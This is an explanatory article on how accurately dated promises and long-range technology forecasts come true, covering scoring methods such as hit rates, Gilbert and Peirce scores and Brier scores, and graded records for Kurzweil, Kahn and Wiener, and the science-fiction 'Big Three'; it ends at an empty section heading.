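# Dated promises in science and technology: how often they are kept and what predicts failure

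## What a dated promise is and how accuracy is measured

A dated promise is a claim, by someone who will do or fund the work, that a stated result will exist by a stated time. Scientists, companies and governments make such promises, usually about a major advance, such as a cure or a new source of power.

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. In 2013 the European Commission awarded a grant of one billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded. By July 2019 there was no simulated brain, as the Atlantic article *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) recounts.

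Other promises have gone better. The US government launched its SunShot Initiative in 2011 to make solar power competitive without subsidies by 2020. For large solar plants, that meant a price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, which the industry reached in 2017, according to the Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017). NREL, the national laboratory for renewable energy, noted the same year that smaller systems for homes and businesses had not yet met their 2020 targets. IBM (2020) promised to build Condor, a quantum chip with 1,000 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), by the end of 2023. It introduced the chip that December, with 1,121 qubits.

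### Four kinds of statement

It is easy to lump all of this together as "predictions", but who is speaking makes a large difference.

A bystander's forecast comes from someone who plays no part in producing the outcome. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century but were not themselves going to build.

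Markram and IBM, by contrast, promised work of their own. People in that position know things that outsiders don't, and they can add staff, drop features or redefine the result to meet the date. They also need money and attention, which gives them a reason to name an early date.

A political target is a date that a government sets in public for a result that others must largely deliver. President Kennedy's 1961 goal of a Moon landing within the decade is the best-known example, and SunShot, which aimed to make solar power cheaper, is a more modest one. It is unclear how much setting the SunShot target contributed to cheap solar power, because NREL attributed one year's fall in costs to cheaper modules and stiffer competition.

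Roadmaps set dates for a series of steps, but the dates hold only if the work is funded. In 1976, American fusion planners drew up several schedules, each based on a different budget. If nobody funds a schedule, its dates lapse, and it is hard to say that anyone has broken a promise.

Of these four, only the bystander's forecast falls outside the definition of a dated promise. But one project can produce several kinds of statement. In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed. Markram replied that his public words were "vision statements", and that the grants had specified scientific milestones, which independent scientists reviewed and the team amended as circumstances changed. By this account, the talk made a promise, while the grants set out a roadmap that was on course. The distinction has some merit, since a funder who read the grant knew more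 than someone who watched the talk. But a milestone that the team may amend is a weak test, and a tally of the grant milestones alone would record a success even though the public remembers a failure.

The distinction also matters because researchers who score predictions in bulk have mostly studied forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew on 16 documents, among them United Nations projections, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and Kahn and Wiener's book. Two came from NASA, which would build some of what it forecast, so the distinction is not exact here. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 statements about 2020 from sources that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Where a source had written that a technology was possible if certain research went well,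 Kott and Perconti cut the condition and kept the date, which turns a roadmap into a plain forecast. Evidence about promises comes mainly from project records, where one can compare planned dates and costs with actual ones.

Success rates for forecasts and promises aren't interchangeable, because early results should be scored differently. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the date. SunShot set its solar price target nine years ahead, which allows 2.7 years either way. Solar power reached that price three years early, so this rule would count it as a miss. That is sensible for a forecast, because anyone who had planned around 2020 would have planned wrongly, but it would be absurd to call a promise broken because its target was met early.

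### Horizon, resolution and date error

The horizon is the time between making a claim and the date it names. It was ten years for Markram, nine for SunShot and three for Condor.

Resolution is the decision, once the date has come, on whether the claim came true. Sometimes the promiser makes that decision. In the autumn of 2025 the AI company OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it meant an AI system that does clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It published a good deal of data with the announcement, which showed that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is consistent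 with "under human direction". Still, OpenAI chose the goal, defined its terms and judged the result, whereas anyone with a price list could check the cost of solar power.

The hit rate is the share of resolved claims that came true, where "resolved" means that somebody managed to check the outcome. Mullins found 761 forecasts precise enough to assess, but could establish what had happened for only 435 of them, or 57%. Vague claims, for which judges have had to devise special rules, are also easily left out.

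Date error is the year an event happened minus the year predicted, so a positive number means it came late. SunShot's date error for large plants was minus three years, and Condor's was zero. The brain simulation Markram promised has no date error because it does not exist yet. An average of date errors therefore leaves out every promise that has not come true, which makes a set of promises look more punctual than it was.

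The base rate is how often claims or projects of a given kind have succeeded in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Choosing the class requires judgement. One could compare Markram's promise with other large scientific collaborations or with other attempts to simulate a nervous system, and the two classes may have different base rates.

### Why a hit rate is not enough

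*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early case in meteorology where a high percentage of correct forecasts was misleading. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He got 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts right. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

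Tornadoes struck on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%. Finley predicted a tornado on 100 occasions and was right on 28 of them. That 28% is far below his overall accuracy of 96.6%, but it is about fifteen times the base rate, so he clearly had some ability to predict tornadoes. Grand promises are more like his tornado warnings than his full set of forecasts, because they mostly concern things that seldom happen. If 28% of them came true, we would need a base rate to tell whether that was poor or remarkable.

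Gilbert corrected for this by subtracting the hits expected from luck alone. One hundred warnings issued at random would hit about 1.8 tornadoes (100 × 51 / 2,803). Finley forecast a tornado, or one struck, or both, on 123 occasions. Gilbert's score subtracts 1.8 from both the 28 hits and the 123 occasions, then divides the first result by the second to give 0.216, where 1 would be perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he had forecast one (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.523. The same forecasts therefore score 0.97, 0.52 or 0.22, depending on how the measure allows for difficulty.

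### Stated confidence and the Brier score

Finley's forecasts were simply yes or no. Most people who make claims about the future are surer of some than of others, and a hit rate doesn't measure this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of someone whose predictions come true half the time, which is a fine result if they gave each a 50% chance but a bad one if they gave each 90%.

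Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a check of 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but they were much too confident.

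People who make dated promises seldom give the numbers needed for this check. Markram's sentence in Oxford continued with the words "if we do succeed", but those words don't show how likely he thought success was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company might fail completely at its goal but gave no probability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

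Where there are numbers, the usual way to grade them is the score that Brier proposed. In its modern form, for n claims with stated probabilities p and outcomes o (1 if the claim came true, 0 if not), it is:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a company promises a battery, a vaccine and a reactor by 2030. Two people estimate the probability that each promise will be kept, and only the battery arrives.

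| Claim | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Enthusiast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Vaccine | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Reactor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.14 | | 0.54 |

The company's hit rate is one in three whoever is watching. The two observers' scores are far apart, and the enthusiast would have done better by tossing a coin. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and figures from older papers need halving.)

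Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. If the true chance of a claim is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fools only himself.

The term q(1 − q) is more awkward because it depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.018 for a tornado in Finley's districts. Someone who knew only how rare tornadoes are could have announced a 1.8% chance on all 2,803 occasions and scored about 0.018, far better than the 0.14 of the cautious forecaster in the table. Calibration has the same weakness. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips.

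Brier scores therefore also need to be adjusted for difficulty. When many people answer the same question, each person's score can be compared with the crowd's. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this by subtracting the score of the crowd's median forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a variant from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting by AI models, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. Old predictions usually have no crowd to compare with. Muehlhauser suggests using a straight-line continuation of the earlier trend as the baseline, or a poll of educated people from the time, but finds that historical studies seldom have either. He also finds the random-guess baseline in Mullins's study unconvincing.

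Luck is the other difficulty, and for promises it may be the worse one. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates how much two forecasters' scores must differ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02. The author had won a World Cup forecasting contest of 64 matches by 0.002. The required gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so over ten questions it would be about 0.06. A handful of dated promises from one company is far too few to show whether it predicts its own schedule slightly better than a rival does.

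### From retrospective studies to tournaments

Systematic checking of technology forecasts began in the 1970s, long after meteorologists had started checking weather forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what had happened, and judged that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reported how a panel of technologists and futurists rated Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations after the century ended. These studies relied on old predictions, most of which gave no probabilities. For a project reported in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' probabilities before the events. He wrote precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so that he knew how well random guessing would do. His later Good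 Judgment Project applied this approach in a forecasting tournament, where many people compete on the same questions. Retrospective studies continued too: Mullins's firm scored some 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2011, then turned to longer-range ones for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Kott and Perconti published their military study in 2018. Today the forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, and ForecastBench issues about 500 questions every two weeks. Tournaments have produced the field's clearest measurements, but mostly for short-range forecasts. Most Good Judgment Project questions came due within one to six months, so for promises that run a decade or more, researchers still depend heavily on old predictions and project records.

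## How judges decide whether a prediction came true

To score old predictions, judges extract the claims from the text, decide what each one means, choose a rule for success, look for evidence, grade each claim and, if they can, compare the result with a baseline. Their choices can differ at every step. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and his graders have made such different choices that his hit rate ranges from 7% to 94%.

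### Extracting a claim and fixing its meaning

Few authors write their predictions as a list. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts and discarded eight because they were causal statements or used words like "perhaps". Kott and Perconti dropped vague phrases such as "growing role of information" and merged statements that several of their sources shared. Arb Research, a research firm, searched 475 files of nonfiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), most of the predictions it found had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. That kept the sample large, but a prediction can't really be called late when someone else set its date decades afterwards.

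Judges also disagree about hedged predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists in 2022, objects that Arb marked a prediction correct when it said only what "may well" happen to human creativity. Luu leaves such predictions out because nothing could prove them false.

Next the judges have to settle what the words mean. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary of vague terms so that everyone would read them the same way, and added rules for awkward cases. For instance, if a forecaster had named a range of years, the team measured the date error from the midpoint.

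### Success rules

Suppose an engineer promises in 1990 that robots will deliver medicines on hospital wards by 2000. A complete robot passes its hospital tests in 1999, and the first hospitals start using such robots regularly in 2004. Judges would reach different verdicts on this promise depending on which of five common rules they applied.

| Rule | What has to happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
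| True by the date | Robots are at work on wards by the end of 2000 | False, four years late |
| Within 30% of the horizon | Robots start work between 1997 and 2003 | False, by one year |
| Working prototype | A complete robot passes its tests by 2000 | True |
| Wide adoption | For example, 30% of hospitals have one by 2000 | False, and possibly still false long after 2004 |
| Partial credit | Judges grade how much of the claim holds in 2000 | Perhaps 0.25 or 0.5 |

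Mullins's 30% rule allows a wider window for longer-range forecasts. If the engineer had made the same promise in 1970, the window would have run from 1991 to 2009, and the promise would have counted as a success despite the same four-year delay. The verdict also depends on what the judges decided the promise meant. If they take it to mean that such a robot will exist, the event happened in 1999 and the engineer passes the first two tests as well.

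Kott and Perconti used the prototype rule. They counted a forecast as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the developed world, had demonstrated the system at technology readiness level 8, which means that a complete system has passed its tests. (Level 9, the highest, means that the system is proven in use.) A system that was on sale or in experimental use also counted. They chose this rule because armies often field new weapons only when a war requires it, and they wanted to score forecasts of technology, not politics. The rule is fair for weapons, but it would be very lenient for a cure or a power station, because most people who hear such a promise expect to be able to use the result.

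Requiring wide adoption is a much stricter test than requiring a first sale. Kott and Perconti describe a forecasting project that counts a technology as having arrived when it reaches 30% adoption in industrialised countries, which can be many years after it first goes on sale.

Partial credit helps when a forecaster gets half of a complicated claim right. Kott and Perconti let their graders choose values from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and Mullins recorded a forecast of 40% efficient solar cells as partly realised when the actual figure was 36%. But averages of such grades are easy to misread. Ten claims that each earn 0.5 produce an accuracy of 50%, although none fully came true.

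The judging rule can change which forecasting method looks best. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that happened at all.

### Evidence, grades and a baseline

It can be hard to establish whether a prediction came true. Mullins's team wanted two independent sources for each verdict but had to accept one for 15% of verdicts, often because only one agency had authoritative data. They also recorded how much interpretation each verdict needed. Only 22% needed none, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot.

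Forecasts that nobody can check make the overall success rate uncertain. Mullins's team could check 57% of the forecasts in its set. If, for example, 40% of those had succeeded, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere between 23% and 66%, depending on how the unchecked ones turned out.

Graders with the same evidence may still disagree. Kott and Perconti recruited ten senior technologists from the US Army, and between four and ten of them graded each statement. Six gave half marks to a statement about a combat aircraft using tilting rotors, and one gave it none. Kott and Perconti settled such splits by taking the prevailing view, with extra weight for the graders they thought most knowledgeable, rather than averaging the marks. This is sensible but adds their own judgement to the graders'. Arb put ambiguous cases and near misses in a separate category, which Karnofsky left out of the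 hit rate. Asimov scores 44% that way, but would score 35% if the ambiguous cases counted as misses.

A baseline would show whether 44% is a good score. Arb's graders tried to estimate how hard each prediction had been, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). But they were guessing, decades later, what had seemed obvious at the time, and Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. He advises people to read the predictions and judge for themselves.

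### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

In 2019, Muehlhauser examined how much a grantmaker should rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He concluded, for seven reasons, that we can learn very little from old forecasts of this kind.

1. Many are too vague to judge. A forecast from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. But a forecast from 1964 promised "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Another from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given the growth of the internet, that came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.
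2. Some are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. At best they wrote "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different things.
4. There is usually no baseline to compare them with.
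5. The forecasters had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them.
6. Very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others. A method may look good only because the people who used it picked easier questions.
7. Past forecasters worked on different questions, with different training, so their record may not carry over to forecasts that people make now.

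Careful grading helps with the first two problems, but judges cannot recover a probability that nobody wrote down. Muehlhauser said that his organisation would keep making numerical forecasts and check them as they came due. He did not conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible.

### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 he claimed that 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct". Together these give the 86% he was still quoting to Fortune (2017).

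To get an outside opinion on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false" for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Nine people recruited online made 531 assessments, and a second group took part through Youtopia, a site where people earn points for good deeds. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the volunteer grading with 34 people, this time for the 2019 predictions.

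| Grader | Claims | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | True, or due within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | True, or due within a couple of years | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 30% |
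| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | "True" or "weakly true" in 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | 59, with dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

The first four rows cover the same book and the same year. Predictions that came true late explain little of the difference between the rows. Excluding the 12 predictions that Kurzweil thought would come true soon lowers his rate only to 78%, and Armstrong already allowed two extra years for predictions to come true.

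Most of the difference between verdicts comes from how people read a prediction's wording. Armstrong told volunteers to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and to give no benefit of the doubt (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, 2013). Kurzweil judged his own predictions more generously. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" by counting the printer on a person's desk, and added that counting each core of a multi-core chip would soon bring the total above twelve. He also maintained that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009, but IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey that expected them to make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

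Kurzweil replies that "common" does not mean "universal", and that critics pick a few misses from a long list. The second point is a good reason to prefer people who graded the whole list. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes, who also went through the 2009 predictions, found most of them wrong.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage got half marks even though its only bold prediction had failed. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, one mistake is counted four times.

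Luu scored a different list of predictions by a stricter rule. He took his list from Wikipedia, because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86%. More than half of its entries are about 2019, a year the 86% does not cover. Luu also required every part of a prediction to be true. One prediction was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu scored this as a miss because only the book-sized ones had arrived, whereas Kurzweil had called a very similar sentence essentially correct. They also disagreed about computer displays in eyeglasses, which Kurzweil counted as a hit because some military units and companies had them. Luu counted this prediction as a miss because pilots already wore such displays in 1999, so a few users in 2009 did not show that it had come true. Luu found 4 hits in 59, or 7 in 62 if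 he included some arguable cases.

Luu also disputes how Armstrong added up the grades for 2019. Armstrong pooled every grade from every volunteer and found that 12% were "true". Luu calls this figure meaningless because volunteers could skip questions. Luu's method is to average the grades for each statement and round to the nearest point on the scale, which makes only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) "true". But 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105 statements, so skipping can't have distorted Armstrong's total much. Averaging also pulls grades towards the middle of the scale. Under Luu's method, only 32 statements, or 30%, are "false", although Karnofsky puts the share of flatly "false" verdicts at 52%. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Kurzweil was completely right, because it reflects how seldom the volunteers agreed that he was.

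For the 2009 predictions, the best available figure is the volunteers' 30% to 42%, because people other than the author graded the whole list using written instructions. The figure is still rough, since there were few graders and the two groups differed by 12 percentage points under nearly the same instructions. Luu's 7% is fair for the stricter standard and harder list it was based on.

Scores of 30% to 42% don't establish whether the predictions were impressive. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, but when readers asked how to calculate the chance rate, the reply was that this was a "subjective impression". His volunteers didn't mark predictions down for being obvious, and the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gave breathing oxygen as an example of something to mark true. Luu notes that the correct predictions on his own list were mostly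 dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse.

### Claims that vanish and technologies that nobody predicted

All these graders worked from a text that anyone can still read, but many predictions leave no such record. *How accurate are your forecasts*, a 2009 article about professional futurists, explains that their forecasts often belong to clients and stay private, and that there is little incentive to re-examine forecasts that later events have made obsolete. Gelman (2020), in *People make bad forecasts, then they move on*, is more troubled by forecasters who repeat a projection after the data have refuted it, and gives the US Department of Transportation as an example.

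If records of failed promises disappear more often than records of kept ones, the measured hit rate will be too high. Suppose a company makes 20 dated promises, keeps 8, and removes 7 of the 12 it broke from its website. A judge who finds only the remaining 13 will report a hit rate of 62%, when the real one is 40%.

Forecasters sometimes repeat a claim with a later date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine in the 1970s at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) and later changed the date to "1970s and 1980s", as Luu recounts. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, 18 years after his original deadline. A judge has to score the first version, because a forecaster who can keep moving the date can never be wrong. But someone who grades only Kurzweil's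 1999 book will miss the 2001 essay.

People who grade their own predictions, as Kurzweil did and as OpenAI did with its research intern, can at least make it hard for a claim to disappear. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is the second of these reviews. Brooks still grades himself, but the list and the dates are public, so readers can check his verdicts and would notice if a prediction went missing.

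Grading a list of predictions does not reveal which important technologies the list left out. Finley's judges could tell how many tornadoes he had failed to forecast because they had a full count, but there is no agreed list of every important technology that arrived. Kurzweil's 2010 report names social networks, wikis and blogs among the great changes of the preceding few years, yet his 86% score would be the same whether or not he had foreseen them. To measure what he missed, a judge would have to list the main technologies of 2009 without looking at his book, then count how many were in it.

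## How many published predictions came true

Most studies that scored predictions from books, magazines and essays found that between a fifth and a half came true. The scoring rules differed so much between studies that this rough agreement may be partly coincidence.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise checked 1,556 American predictions and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Including those still under way was generous, because a change forecast in 1900 could be unfinished more than seventy years later and still count as a success.

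The textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives Wise's results for 18 areas of technology. In the median area, 45% of forecasts were right, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. Housing did worst, with about 4 of 22 forecasts right (18%), and new materials did best, with about 14 of 18 (78%). With so few forecasts in these two areas, chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

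Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. This weakens the case for trusting a promise because of the promiser's qualifications, although predicting what a whole field will do is a different task from predicting one's own project. People who expected things to stay as they were did no better than people who expected change, so predicting no change was not an easy way to score well, as it was for a tornado forecaster, who could be right 98% of the time by never predicting a tornado. Wise also found that people predicted technologies better than they predicted their effects.

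### Products that were supposed to sell

The management scientist Steven Schnaars examined hundreds of predictions from books, magazines and industry reports for *Megamistakes* (1989). About 20% proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

Many of these were forecasts of growing markets, which could come true only if many people bought the product soon. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, includes a forecast for the fax machine. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, one executive expected sales to climb to 500,000 within a few years. They reached nearly 300,000 in 1987. The telephone company AT&T did worse with its picture phone. A 1969 study for the company forecast that Americans would have three million by 1985, but customers who tried the service decided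 they could do without the picture.

Video calls are now routine, so a judge who asked only whether people would eventually make them would count the prediction as right, though decades late. Several other predictions that Schnaars counted as failures have since come true in much the same way. Ignoring the dates is a reasonable way to judge the forecasters' imagination, but it would not have helped AT&T, which needed customers by 1985.

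A year before *Megamistakes*, Schnaars co-wrote *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey*, which found almost the reverse. 80% of the magazine's outlooks were right about the general direction in which an industry would move. But they covered only one year ahead, and it is much easier to predict that an industry will grow than how many picture phones it will sell. Still, the outlooks' specific forecasts were on average more accurate than a naive method in all five industries studied.

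### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's list offers a cleaner test, because everything on it had the same deadline and the authors gave some idea of how confident they were. Albright recruited eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities, who rated all 100 innovations independently on this scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
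3. "Not yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the innovations were hits, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. Among the worst were human hibernation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field exceeded about 50%.

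The threshold is stricter than it looks. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It would pass if one of the seven had chosen "Bingo" instead. But some forecasts were worded in ways that were very easy to satisfy, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which was among the forecasts that divided the judges most. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the hundred forecasts had happened at all.

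Mullins's team checked 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%. Under her 30% rule, an event forecast for 2000 could arrive up to ten years early or late and still count as a success. Her result is compatible with Albright's, because with only 32 forecasts, the gap of 7.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The record looks bad because the predictions were so confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant to give each innovation a 90% chance, and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

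Muehlhauser considers two readings of Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations. In the milder one, they agreed only that most of the innovations had "a great likelihood", perhaps 65 to 90%, and would have expected something like 60 to 85 of them to come true. He prefers the stronger reading, in which every innovation was very likely, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second list, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%.

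That last inference is a little too strong, since "less likely" could describe the lists on average. Kahn and Wiener also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, though Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that are hard to read as anything but predictions. But 45 hits is too few on either reading of "less likely". Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time, and Kahn and Wiener appear to have done considerably worse.

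### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, and that the few who became famous for being right shouldn't be used to judge the rest. He therefore wanted to check people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were, and asked Arb Research to score the predictions in Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein's nonfiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

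The table below shows how many predictions came true, counting only those on which Arb reached a clear verdict. All were for dates about 30 or more years ahead. "Technology only" means predictions about what technology would be able to do, not its effects on the economy and culture. "Difficult" means predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 on its five-point difficulty scale, because they went beyond the trend of the time or were oddly detailed.

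| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology only, with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

All three did better on technology alone, which fits Wise's finding that its effects are harder to foresee. The difficulty ratings are less convincing, because Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than his others, the opposite of what one would expect. This could easily be luck, since there were only 24 difficult predictions. It could also be hindsight, because a detailed prediction looks more impressive if it came true.

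The predictions in the last column are the closest to dated promises. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Arb judged 11 of them right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. Karnofsky wanted to quote two of Asimov's failures from this group, but there was only one, so he added an easier prediction. One of Clarke's successes, a 1964 forecast that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, met the strict criteria when Karnofsky began writing. Arb then lowered its difficulty rating to 3, which disqualified it, but Karnofsky still thinks it is the most impressive of the lot.

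Asimov's best predictions were specific. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works", and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

Arb needed about eight weeks for all this, so repeating it for other people would take a long time. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, announced an attempt to automate parts of the work, and *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* describes the trial. Spicer gave one newspaper article by Asimov to two OpenAI language models of the time, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions on different runs, while o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model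 found 15 predictions, which covered 10 of Arb's 14, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. It missed two predictions about birth rates, perhaps because its instructions were to extract only technological ones, and two about space.

Spicer found this promising, and it probably was for extracting predictions. The scores are weaker evidence. The model tended to grade more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's. Some of the agreement may therefore come from these adjustments, and checking that would require testing the model on articles that weren't used to make them.

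### Is that record fine or poor?

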